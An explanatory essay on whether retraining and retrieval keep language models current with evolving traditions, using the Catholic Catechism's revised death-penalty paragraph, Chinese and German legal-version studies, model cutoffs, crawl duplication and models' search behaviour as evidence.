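# Whether retraining and retrieval keep AI interpretations current with living traditions

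## What it would mean for an AI system to keep up with a living tradition

A living tradition is a community that keeps arguing about and revising the meaning of its shared texts, rules or practices. Churches and schools of religious law are the usual examples, but legal systems, professions and the speakers of a language also fit. Many people now ask large language models about such traditions. These programs learn to write from very large collections of text, each of which ends at some date, while the traditions continue to change. Critics fear that this leads to freezing, in which a model keeps presenting a past state of a tradition as its present state, or even slows the tradition's change because members start relying on the model's account of it. The usual reply is that developers retrain their models from time to time and that models can look up current sources.

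Whether the reply holds depends on what counts as keeping up with a living tradition. The best-known account of such a tradition is the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's. *After Virtue* (1981) defines it as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", one that is partly about the goods the tradition exists to pursue. Its members answer people long dead and expect successors to answer them, and they carry on the argument through institutions and habits as well as books. In a passage that Waggish's *alasdair macintyre on tradition* reproduces, MacIntyre says that the common life of a university, a farm or a hospital consists in good part of a continuous argument over what a university, good farming or good medicine is. Vital traditions, he wrote, "embody continuities of conflict", and he held that a tradition that has become "Burkean" (after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender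 of inherited custom) is dying or already dead.

If MacIntyre is right that a tradition is a continuing argument, quoting its latest ruling is not enough to describe its present state. A ruling settles some questions and raises others, and the losing side may still be large and in good standing. An up-to-date description also has to include who now disagrees with whom, and about what.

MacIntyre's picture plays down how much of any tradition is repetition. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop on cultural AI, describes generative AI as "mechanized/prosthetic tradition" because it produces text by formula, much of human culture is also formulaic, and formulas are traditional. So repeating a formula does not violate a tradition, but it becomes a problem when an AI system keeps producing the old formula after the community has amended it.

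### Weights, cutoffs, retraining and retrieval

To train a language model, software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, but each fact is spread across many weights and the text is not stored as pages. A model's stored knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

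This procedure favours whatever is frequent. Suppose that 900 documents complete a sentence about a religious teaching with an older wording and 100 with a newer one, and that nothing earlier in the sentence tells the two groups apart. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real continuation. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the old wording a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.1, even if every member of the community now uses the new one. A cue such as a date can separate the groups, and later stages of training, in which developers reward preferred answers, can shift the odds, but the model still starts from the frequencies in past text. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that this is still true of current models, which predict from patterns already observed and so remain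 open to the biases of the sample.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. The reported cutoff is the date when the developer says the training data ends. The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge of a given subject is reliable, and the two dates may differ.

Retraining produces a new or updated model from data that includes newer text. It changes what the model produces unaided, including passing remarks that no user would think to check. The older text usually stays in the collection, so the newer reading is added to the older one rather than replacing it. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, a study of questions about German statutes, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) point to the risk that a legal model updated only on the newest material loses older law still needed for historical cases.

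Retrieval does not change a model's weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a set of documents and gives the model relevant passages to use in its answer. The documents may come from the open web or from a curated corpus, which someone selects and maintains. As Prior and colleagues note, retrieval has become the standard way to add new information without retraining. One of their examples is the Statutory Research Assistant, which splits a legal code into single provisions and has a model classify them. When the law changes, its operators can update the collection of statutes without changing the model. However, the model still has the interpretation it learned in training, which can influence its answer even when the retrieved text differs.

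### Value-lock, and the reply to it

Before chatbots were common, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of this freezing in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They called it "value-lock", in which technology that relies on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". They were concerned about social movements, which change language on purpose. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and sooner after the event, and also wrote and revised articles on earlier incidents. A model trained before that work would reflect the older framing.

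Bender and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that retraining would solve this. They thought even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain fully often enough to keep up with such change. And a movement that receives little documentation or media attention leaves little text for a model to learn from. They allowed that fine-tuning, a cheaper form of retraining on a smaller set of documents, might help if someone chose the documents carefully and found a way to check the result. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) makes a related argument in its discussion of value lock-in, adding that people pick up a model's categories and use them in their own writing, which makes those categories more common in the data for the next model.

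In its strongest form, the reply to these worries is that every model is somewhat out of date, but the lag doesn't matter much. A community that revises its reading writes about the revision, often at length, and that writing enters the next training collection. The Wikipedia case supports this reply as well as the worry, since the editors also rewrote the record of older events, in a source that developers use. The doubt about cost looks weaker than it did in 2021. Prior and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.1 and 5.2 in a paper published in May 2026, and a study of Chinese law published that August tested GPT-5.4, though a new version number does not guarantee newer data. Between models, retrieval can supply the community's own current page. Books are harder to update than models, since a superseded handbook stays on the shelf with the old rule in it.

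This is a good reply to the charge that models cannot receive new text. It has much less to offer on coverage, and it treats being current as a single thing, namely possession of the latest text. There are at least three things that a user might reasonably want:

- that the system know the latest position;
- that it apply the version that governs the question asked, which may be an older one;
- that it represent the disputes now open.

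### One paragraph of the Catechism

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official compendium of Catholic teaching, has had three wordings on the death penalty in under thirty years. *A pena de morte e aquele “não” cada vez mais forte* (Cernuzio, 2025), an article for the Vatican's news service, quotes the first two. According to the 1992 edition, traditional teaching recognised the right and duty of public authority to punish in proportion to the crime, without excluding death in cases of extreme gravity. The definitive Latin text of 1997 narrowed this to cases where execution is, in the English version given in Catholic Culture's *Capital Punishment*, "the only possible way of effectively defending human lives". In 2018 Pope Francis replaced paragraph 2267 with a text that calls capital punishment "inadmissible" on the ground that it attacks a person's dignity and inviolability (Congregation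 for the Doctrine of the Faith, 2018).

Readers can check both the current and previous wording of paragraph 2267 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* on the Vatican's own sites, but on separate pages. The online *Catechism* has the 2018 paragraph, which acknowledges that people long thought execution an appropriate response to grave crimes, but the page carries no notice that an earlier version existed. For the older wording, readers have to consult the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018), which quotes its main phrases with slight differences. For example, the letter has "the only practicable way" where the English edition had "the only possible way".

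An AI system that describes Catholic teaching on the death penalty using the 1997 wording is making an error of staleness, which means applying a superseded rule or reading as if it still held. The 2018 change should be easy to keep up with, since it is eight years old and famous. Global News' *Pope Leo declares death penalty ‘inadmissible’* reports that Pope Leo XIV restated it on 10 October 2026. Yet official sources can still mislead a system that looks things up. A chapter of the US bishops' catechism for adults, the USCCB's *Fifth Commandment*, still quoted the older paragraph in a copy from July 2025, including its phrase that cases for execution are "very rare, if not practically non-existent".

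A change can also be hard to date. Francis used the decisive sentence in an address in October 2017 and approved the new paragraph on 11 May 2018, and the Vatican published it on 2 August. The previous revision took longer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican Stiffens Opposition to Death Penalty*, the Catechism of 1997 took up a papal position that was already more than two years old. A model whose data ended between the pope's statement and the revision would have had his new teaching but only the old text of the Catechism.

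The second requirement is to answer from the version that governs the case, which may not be the newest. For example, the 1997 text of the Catechism governs whether a Catholic juror who voted for a death sentence in 2005 could have appealed to it. The juror could have done so only if no bloodless means would have protected people from the offender. A system that answers from the 2018 text shows recency bias, the error of preferring a newer rule where an older one governs. The date of the act doesn't always decide which version applies, however. Under canon 1313 of the Church's criminal law, whose Latin text CanonLaw.info reproduces, if the law changes after an offence, the version more favourable to the accused applies. That canon concerns penalties and has no bearing on how to read a catechism, but it illustrates that choosing the governing version can require a rule, and that the rule can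 differ between branches of one tradition.

The open disputes are harder still. The Congregation's letter called the 2018 text an authentic development of doctrine that does not contradict earlier teaching, but critics reject that claim. When Leo remarked in 2025 that someone who opposes abortion but favours the death penalty is "not really pro-life", Catholic Insight's *Leo, Francis and Tradition on the Death Penalty* (2025) reported dismay among Catholics and called the remark a sophism at odds with two millennia of doctrine. Theologians who accept the revision also disagree about what it means. Payne interviewed several of them for *Is it ever morally OK to execute a criminal?* (2026). Monsignor Stuart Swetland, who heads a Catholic college in Kansas, told him that theologians are "still working to figure out" what "inadmissible" means, though Swetland himself holds that intending a person's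 death is always wrong. The Dominican theologian Thomas Petri noted that the Catechism avoids the term "intrinsically evil", which would rule out every exception. He reads the paragraph as a judgement about how societies should now punish, and can imagine an exception if there were no nonlethal way to protect innocent life. The disagreement is therefore about whether the Church has stated a principle about killing or a conclusion about modern states with secure prisons.

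A system that recites paragraph 2267 correctly will miss all of this. Global News summarises the teaching as saying the death penalty is inadmissible "in all circumstances", words that are not in the paragraph and that would settle the question theologians dispute. A system could just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat the matter as one of opinion, with the pope on one side and the majority on the other. Payne reports that most US Catholics support the death penalty, although those who attend Mass regularly are much more likely to oppose it, but official teaching ranks above polls in the church. Swetland stressed that the Catechism uses the verb "teaches", which makes the paragraph more than a policy with which Catholics may freely differ. Retrieving the best available page, the Vatican's own, provides the latest position but almost nothing about the earlier version or the dispute.

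### Why so much of the evidence comes from law

A researcher scoring answers about paragraph 2267 would need judges of Catholic teaching, and those judges would disagree. Answers about statutes are easier to score. A legislature changes the text on a known day, archives keep the old versions, and the correct answer to a question can change from one day to the next. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark of legal timekeeping, includes tasks in which a model must give the date a version took effect, pick the version in force on a given day, or decide whether a version was in force at all. Anyone with the archive can mark the answers. Prior and colleagues also built their German questions on dated versions.

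Legal cases also show that knowing the versions of a law and applying the right one are separate abilities. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after the Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in 2021. The older statutes still governed many of these cases because they concerned earlier events. The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these judgments, asked which provisions applied and in which version, and compared the answers with the provisions the courts had cited. All nine scored above 0.70 where the new Code governed and below 0.25 where the old law did. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 per cent of the errors were citations of the Code where an earlier statute applied.

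Lack of knowledge does not explain this well. Shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or from an older statute, the same models were right 88 to 100 per cent of the time. They also scored above 80 per cent on questions about the rules for choosing between versions. These tests were small (50 and 16 questions), and recognising a provision is easier than finding the right one for a messy set of facts. But a weak hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini-3.1-Pro from about 0.14 to about 0.5 on the old-law cases, which would be surprising if it lacked the relevant knowledge. The same kind of hint left Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.13 or lower. Retraining on more text about the old statutes seems poorly suited to fixing a model that can already recognise them.

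Even in law, the correct answer is not always as certain as it looks. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, distinguishes whether a rule is in force from whether it applies to a case, and studies South Korea's definition of a small or medium enterprise. New revenue ceilings took effect in 2015, but a transitional article at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A firm above the ceilings could therefore still qualify in March 2017, although the main text of the statute does not show this. Bae wrote the rule as a program and compared its results with the status that listed companies had disclosed, across 10,901 firm-years. Adding the transitional article raised agreement from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent.

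What happened to such firms after March 2018 depends on a disputed clause. The disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 firm-years where the two readings differ, but this falls well short of settling the dispute. Most tests of legal programs use an answer key written by someone who read the same law, and Bae warns that a program can then score well by sharing the grader's reading. The same caution applies to any test of whether a model has a tradition "right". A benchmark with one correct answer per question also cannot represent an open dispute, so the legal studies measure the first two requirements but barely address the third.

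Customs that change without a decree or a clear date are harder for a model to keep up with. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of remote work, which many employers once thought unprofessional and many now accept. A model trained mostly on text from before the pandemic could repeat the older attitude without getting any checkable fact wrong. The same paper notes that researchers have worked extensively on updating facts in models and much less on updating norms. English speakers' adoption of gender-neutral wording is a similar case, though speakers still disagree about it. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) found that models of the time leaned conservative on such reforms and handled them inconsistently, so their statements about which wording is correct did not reliably match the wording they used.

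A model that picks the wrong version of a law even when given the dates is therefore unlikely to do better with customs, which have no dates. Success with law is less likely to carry over to custom, because the most natural remedy in law is to restrict the search to the versions valid on the relevant day, and customs have no dated versions.

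## How retraining brings a change into a model, and how late

Retraining can bring any change in a tradition into a model if people write about it, even a change of custom that nobody decreed or dated. First, members of the community start to act or believe differently, and eventually somebody writes about it. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, picks up the description. The developer stops collecting data, trains and tests the model, and releases it. People then use that model until they switch to another or the developer withdraws it.

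The first stage has no fixed length. Pope Francis changed the Catechism through public acts, which produced text immediately. A congregation that gradually stops enforcing a rule about dress may produce no text for years, and the first description may come from a visiting sociologist instead of a member. Retraining cannot shorten this stage, because even a model trained on data up to yesterday will describe the old custom if nobody has written about the new one. The later stages are easier to measure because developers publish dates for them.

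### Cutoffs and release dates in late 2026

Anthropic reports two cutoffs for many of its Claude models. Its guide for programmers, *Choosing a model*, defines the training data cutoff as the broader date range of the data, and the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives August 2025 as the training data cutoff and May 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff. For the newer Fable 5.1, both are June 2026.

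The table compares cutoffs with release dates for five models. The dates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's specifications, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. For Fable 5.2, the cutoff comes from Anthropic's *Models overview* and the release date from Online Tech Tips' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2*. For GPT-6 Astra, the cutoff comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the launch date from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The launch date is when OpenAI opened the model to a first group of customers.

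| Model | Training data or knowledge cutoff | Release | Time between, from the end of the cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | about 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | about 4 months |

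These gaps are short compared with those of a printed handbook. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, noted that cutoffs had been moving closer to release dates. They also warned against treating a cutoff as exact, since developers may apply the date only to the main training data and then add later material, such as users' preferences. A release date is a firmer limit, because most developers do not change a model's weights after releasing it.

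The pace of model releases overstates how often models take in new text. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra launched a little under two months after OpenAI's previous family of models, and Anthropic released its three Fable models within five months. But Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with the same June cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a January 2026 cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash also share a cutoff, March 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Pope Leo restated the teaching on the death penalty on 10 October 2026, a month before Fable 5.2 was released but after its June cutoff.

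The longest measurable delay begins after a model's release. Anthropic has committed to keeping Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, promises on its customer page *GPT-6 Astra* to keep that model available until at least 8 September 2027. By those dates, both models' data will be more than sixteen months old. Cheaper models can be more out of date than the leading ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's smallest model was still Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended in February 2025. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, has a cutoff of June 2026.

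People have ordinary reasons to stay on an old model. Anthropic says three of the changes between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can break software written for Fable 5. A publisher that had built a study aid for seminarians on Fable 5 would have to change and retest the program before its readers benefited from the newer data.

Suppose a community publishes a new ruling in July 2026, just after a June cutoff. If the next cutoff comes five months later, the same interval as between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cutoffs, and release takes another four months, the first model with the ruling in its weights appears in about March 2027. Someone who keeps using Fable 5.1 until its earliest possible retirement, in September 2027, will wait fourteen months. A delay of that length is serious for a change in tax law, but matters much less for a teaching that a church revised eight years ago. If models still get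 such a teaching wrong, the cause must be something other than this delay.

### What a model has learned by its cutoff

A reported cutoff does not guarantee that the model learned the last year of its data as well as the years before. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMLagBench* with questions about the news. They had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, then checked the drafts by hand. They kept 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have known before the event, roughly seven for each week. A typical question asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died.

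Each model had to answer briefly or admit that it did not know. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, scored every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions its scores agreed closely with those of two human markers (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). Pęzik and colleagues then put the scores in order of event date and looked for sudden drops with a changepoint algorithm called PELT. The algorithm divides the series into segments so as to minimise

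(sum of the costs of the segments) + β × (number of breaks),

where a segment's cost is low if its scores stay close to their average, and β is a penalty that stops the algorithm from inserting a break at every wobble. The method can therefore find several breaks in one model without anyone deciding in advance how many to expect.

Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell sharply, in line with xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and then to 0.05 after December 2024. The second drop fits Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025. To explain the first, Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained mainly on data ending in early 2023 and later given a more selective update.

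Two details in their results make that explanation less certain. The share of questions that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer rose from 28.7 per cent before the first break to 46.8 per cent after it. If a refusal scores zero, the average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods, so refusals account for almost all of the drop. The model may have declined more often because it had learned less about those months, or because later training had made it cautious about recent events.

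Kimi K2, Gemma 3-27B and two Mistral models, from three other developers, also show a first break in February 2023, within a week of Claude Sonnet 4's. Four companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting their main training data in the same week. A shared cause seems more plausible, such as harder questions from that month onwards or a change in how much news text crawlers could collect.

GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published, is a clearer case of knowledge ending early. Pęzik and colleagues found a single break in September 2023, ten months before July 2024, which they list as its declared cutoff. The average fell from 0.72 to 0.19, while refusals rose only from 5.9 to 32.2 per cent. When asked about events after the break, the model usually answered, so users had no refusal to prompt them to look elsewhere, and its answers were usually wrong.

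Asking a model for its cutoff does not help much either. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o denied knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023, but gave the correct date of their November meeting when told that its cutoff was that month. They could not rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. Still, a model can deny knowledge of an event because of what it has learned about its own cutoff, even when its weights hold the answer.

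These models are no longer current, but developers still report uneven knowledge. Google DeepMind warns that although Gemini 3.8 Flash has a cutoff of March 2026, its knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, fourteen months earlier. The later date is of little use to someone asking about canon law or Islamic finance unless they know whether it applies to that subject.

News questions test whether a model has learned a new fact, such as the date of an actor's death. Keeping current with a living tradition also requires the model to give a revised teaching instead of the one it replaced, when it may have learned both. Pęzik and colleagues mention a similar case from medicine. They asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action, and the model answered from higher, less protective American thresholds without any sign of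 doubt. The European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge appeared to end. This is a single exchange, and the correct answer also depends on which country's rules apply, but it shows how outdated knowledge usually reaches a user, as a confident answer to a question that does not mention dates.

### Old pages in new crawls

The idea of an effective cutoff comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who studied text that exists in many versions. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a copy of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured which month's wording each model found easiest to predict. The measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

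perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ),

so it is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Cheng and colleagues averaged the results for each month, after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, best predicted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the collection. The developers of the RedPajamas models included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the tested model best predicted versions from the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the public training data and found that more than 80 per cent of its Wikipedia text dated from before 2023.

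They traced the mismatch to two causes. The first is that a new crawl contains a lot of old text. Developers get much of their data from Common Crawl, an organisation that periodically publishes large copies of the web. A copy made in 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, because other websites had copied these articles and never updated them. The developers of another model, FalconRW, left out Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned Wikipedia's text from copies elsewhere. It best matched the versions from about January 2020, although its crawls ran to February 2023.

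The second cause is failed deduplication. Before training, developers run software to remove repeated text, but Cheng and colleagues found that it missed many copies that differed only in spacing or footnote numbers. Old versions had had years to spread across the web, so many copies of them stayed in the training data, while the newest version usually appeared once.

Deduplication can also make a model less current even when it works. The developers of the Pile had deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. Cheng and colleagues compared the Pythia model trained on that collection with a version trained after deduplication had removed the extra copies. Without the repetition that had kept the first model current, the second lacked its sharp match with March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff.

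The same thing can easily happen to religious and legal texts. When the Vatican replaced paragraph 2267 on its own site, copies on parish websites, in school materials and in old forum arguments did not change. The US bishops' chapter that still quoted the older wording in July 2025 was one of these unchanged copies. The versions of the Catechism's chapter on killing from before and after 2018 look like near-copies to deduplication software because almost all their text is identical. If the software keeps both, the more widely copied version has more influence on the model. If it keeps only one, it may keep the older one.

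Cheng and colleagues' effective cutoff is the date of the version that a model's predictions resemble most, so it does not mark exactly where reliable knowledge ends. A model that best matches the Wikipedia of 2019 may still know a good deal about 2021. The models they tested were small by present standards, and developers may have improved their filters since then. Outsiders cannot check this for most leading models, because their developers keep the training data private. But the underlying cause remains, since old pages stay on the web until someone takes them down.

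### The new reading's share of the data

Simple arithmetic shows how long old text can outweigh new text. Suppose that S documents state the old reading of a rule when a community changes it, and that from then on people write f documents a year stating the new one. After t years, counted up to the closing of the training data, the new reading's share is

share = ft / (S + ft).

With S = 10,000 and f = 500, the share after two years is 1,000 out of 11,000, or 9 per cent. The two readings have equal shares only when ft equals S, which takes twenty years. A developer can speed this up by weighting newer documents more heavily, for example by repeating them, as The Pile repeats Wikipedia articles. If each new document counts w times, the share becomes wft / (S + wft). With w = 10, it reaches 50 per cent after two years.

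Much depends on how many people write about the change. The table keeps S at 10,000 and varies the rest.

| New documents a year | Share after 2 years | Share after 5 years | Share after 5 years, new documents weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 500 | 9% | 20% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 71% | 96% |

The last row might describe a national law that every solicitor and newspaper discusses, and the first a small religious body's amendment to its rule, announced in a newsletter. Both changes are equally official, but the same retraining schedule works much better for the law. A low value of f represents Bender and colleagues' worry about movements with little documentation.

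The formula assumes that people stop writing documents with the old reading once the community has changed it, but they often continue. If they produce g such documents a year, the new reading's share becomes ft / (S + (f + g)t), which approaches f / (f + g) over time. With g equal to f, the new reading never gets past half. That share would be accurate if the community were evenly divided and wrote in proportion, but misleading if a small group of opponents wrote most of the text or if the g documents were mostly careless copies. Catholic critics of the 2018 revision are part of the tradition's argument, and a good model should be able to state their case, but the number of pages they write doesn't measure the authority of the paragraph.

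Cues in the question and the developer's later training can shift a model's answers away from these shares, as the previous section explained. Many documents about a change also report both readings and state that one replaced the other. One such page may teach a model more about which reading is current than dozens of pages that only quote the old one.

The answers also depend on how software picks words from the model's probabilities. If it always picks the most probable continuation, a reading with 45 per cent of the probability may never appear, and one with 55 per cent may appear every time. A gradual rise in the new reading's share could then produce a sudden switch in the answers. The arithmetic describes how strongly the data favour each reading, but it does not predict what a particular model will answer in a particular year.

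### When the newer text wins

Huang and colleagues found, as the previous section described, that nine models tended to apply China's Civil Code of 2021 even to cases that older law governed. The quantity of old text therefore did not decide which law the models applied. The older statutes on contracts, property and inheritance had been in use for years, and a great many judgments and textbooks cited them. Yet citing an old statute where the Code governed made up at most 14 per cent of any model's errors.

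Strict scoring makes the models look somewhat worse on old-law cases than they are. Huang and colleagues divided the number of provisions a model got right, in the right version, by the number of provisions that either the model or the court cited. A model that named the correct old article and added two unnecessary ones would score one third. But the same rule applied to the cases under the Code, where every model did well, so it cannot explain the gap between the two groups.

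More reasoning did not reliably help. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much. On the old-law cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 at every setting. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at its high setting. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, fell from 0.292 without reasoning to 0.020 with it. The 0.292 was the highest score any model achieved on these cases without help.

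Adding to the question a short explanation of when older law continues to apply raised the accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 0.020 to 0.450. The model's probabilities also became more spread out at the points where it discussed versions of the law. Huang and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that the hint led the model to reconsider a choice it would otherwise have made too quickly.

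So old text does not always prevail, but this result doesn't show that new readings enter models quickly. The Code took effect in January 2021, years before the training data cutoff of any of these models. It has 1,260 articles, replaced a whole group of statutes at once, and prompted a great deal of commentary, including an official comparison of the new articles with the old. In the formula, f was very large and t was several years. A similar test six months after the Code took effect, or on a local regulation that few people wrote about, could easily have had the opposite result.

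Huang and colleagues selected equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases so that they could compare the two. But people who ask a chatbot about a contract today are more often asking about a recent one, to which the Code usually applies. It is therefore sensible for a model to apply current law unless something points to the past. The model's fault is that it applies current law even when the dates in a case call for the old law.

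The same model may then be out of date about one tradition and project recent changes into the past of another. For a famous reform with a fixed date, the new text eventually dominates, and the likelier mistake is to apply the reform to earlier periods, for example by telling a historian that the Catechism of 1997 called the death penalty inadmissible. For an obscure or gradual change, the older text still dominates, and the likelier mistake is to give an outdated account. Giving all new documents more weight makes outdated accounts less common but probably makes the model project changes backwards more often.

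### Faster ways to change the weights

Instead of starting from scratch, developers can train a finished model further, in the same way as before, on newer text. This is called continued pretraining, and it costs far less than a full training run because the new text is only a small fraction of the old. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of the two methods produced a new cutoff, although an update to older weights might leave several breaks in a model's knowledge, like those in some of the models in *LLMLagBench*.

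The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model had learned before. The same weights serve many purposes, so each adjustment that makes the new text more probable also shifts the model's predictions on other subjects, and nothing in the new text corrects the damage. Pęzik and colleagues write that major updates of a model's weights are rare partly because of this risk and partly because adapting very large models is impractical. Anthropic's run of new cutoffs in 2026 suggests that such updates have since become less rare, at least at the largest companies.

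Developers usually guard against forgetting by mixing some of the older training text in with the new. But the old text that preserves a model's Latin or its knowledge of church history also contains the superseded wording, so each update trains the model on the old reading again along with the new. Leaving the old text out isn't a solution either, because a model that forgot the 1997 paragraph could not answer the juror from 2005. A developer would have to sort documents by whether they state the old reading as current or report it as history, and nobody has done this for most traditions.

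Knowledge editing is more targeted. It involves looking for the weights that contribute most to a particular statement and altering them directly, so that the model completes "The capital of this country is" with a different city. It requires no new collection of documents, and a single edit can take minutes. This suits facts with one subject and one answer, but a reinterpretation rarely has that form. An edit could make a model complete a sentence about the death penalty with "inadmissible", but the 2018 revision also bears on what a Catholic politician may support, how to read earlier popes, and what theologians still dispute. An edited model may give the new sentence when asked for it but still reason from the old one elsewhere. Edits also interfere with each other as they accumulate, for the same reason that continued pretraining causes forgetting.

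Developers can also correct a few facts without changing the model's weights, by adding them to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for Anthropic's chatbot mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's data ended the previous November. Developers will include an event as prominent as a presidential election, but almost certainly not an amendment to a monastic order's rule.

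The fastest route would be a model that keeps learning while people use it. As of December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could do this, according to Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). He did find that the company Cursor was updating one narrow product, its code-suggestion model Tab, several times a day. Programmers accept or ignore each suggestion at once, which gives the company a constant supply of corrections. A religious community gives no such signal, and its members may need decades to agree on whether a new reading was a correction.

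Continual learning would also make a model harder to supervise. Wilf-Townsend points out that an audit describes a model as it was on the day of the test, and that ordinary use could later change its behaviour and even undo a developer's corrections. A council of scholars that approved a model's account of its school's teaching in March could not assume that the model would still give the same account in June. With current retraining practices, the account is several months out of date, but it stays the same long enough for someone to check it.

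## How retrieval supplies the current rule, and when it fails

Retrieval can bring a new rule into an answer on the day its community publishes it, without a new model. In an example from Prior and colleagues, a German landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another flat and objects by email on 20 February. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand. The landlord would have been right before 1 January 2025, when section 574b of the German Civil Code still required written form, which means a handwritten signature. The section now requires only text form, so an email is enough. A model trained only on the older law will answer that the objection is invalid unless it retrieves the current section first.

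For retrieval to supply the current rule, the model or the software around it must start a search and write a suitable query. The search system must then rank the right version high enough to be among the few passages given to the model. Finally, the model must answer from that passage instead of from its stored knowledge, and apply it correctly to the case. A mistake at any of these steps can produce the landlord's answer.

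### Deciding to search, and writing the query

Many assistants let the model decide whether to search, and models differ widely in how often they do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts from real users to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The developers' instructions explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still far more than GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

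Searching more often did not always improve the answers. A language model rated their accuracy on a scale up to five. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its rating was 2.81 with search off and 3.50 with search on. The rating for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most, fell slightly with search on, from 3.41 to 3.29.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90 per cent of the news questions and only 1 per cent of the others. Each model's score on the news questions, from −1 to 1, rose when it searched and answered correctly and usually fell when it did not search. Both models scored about 0.84 on questions with a cue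 such as a year or the word "recent", and just under 0.6 on those without one.

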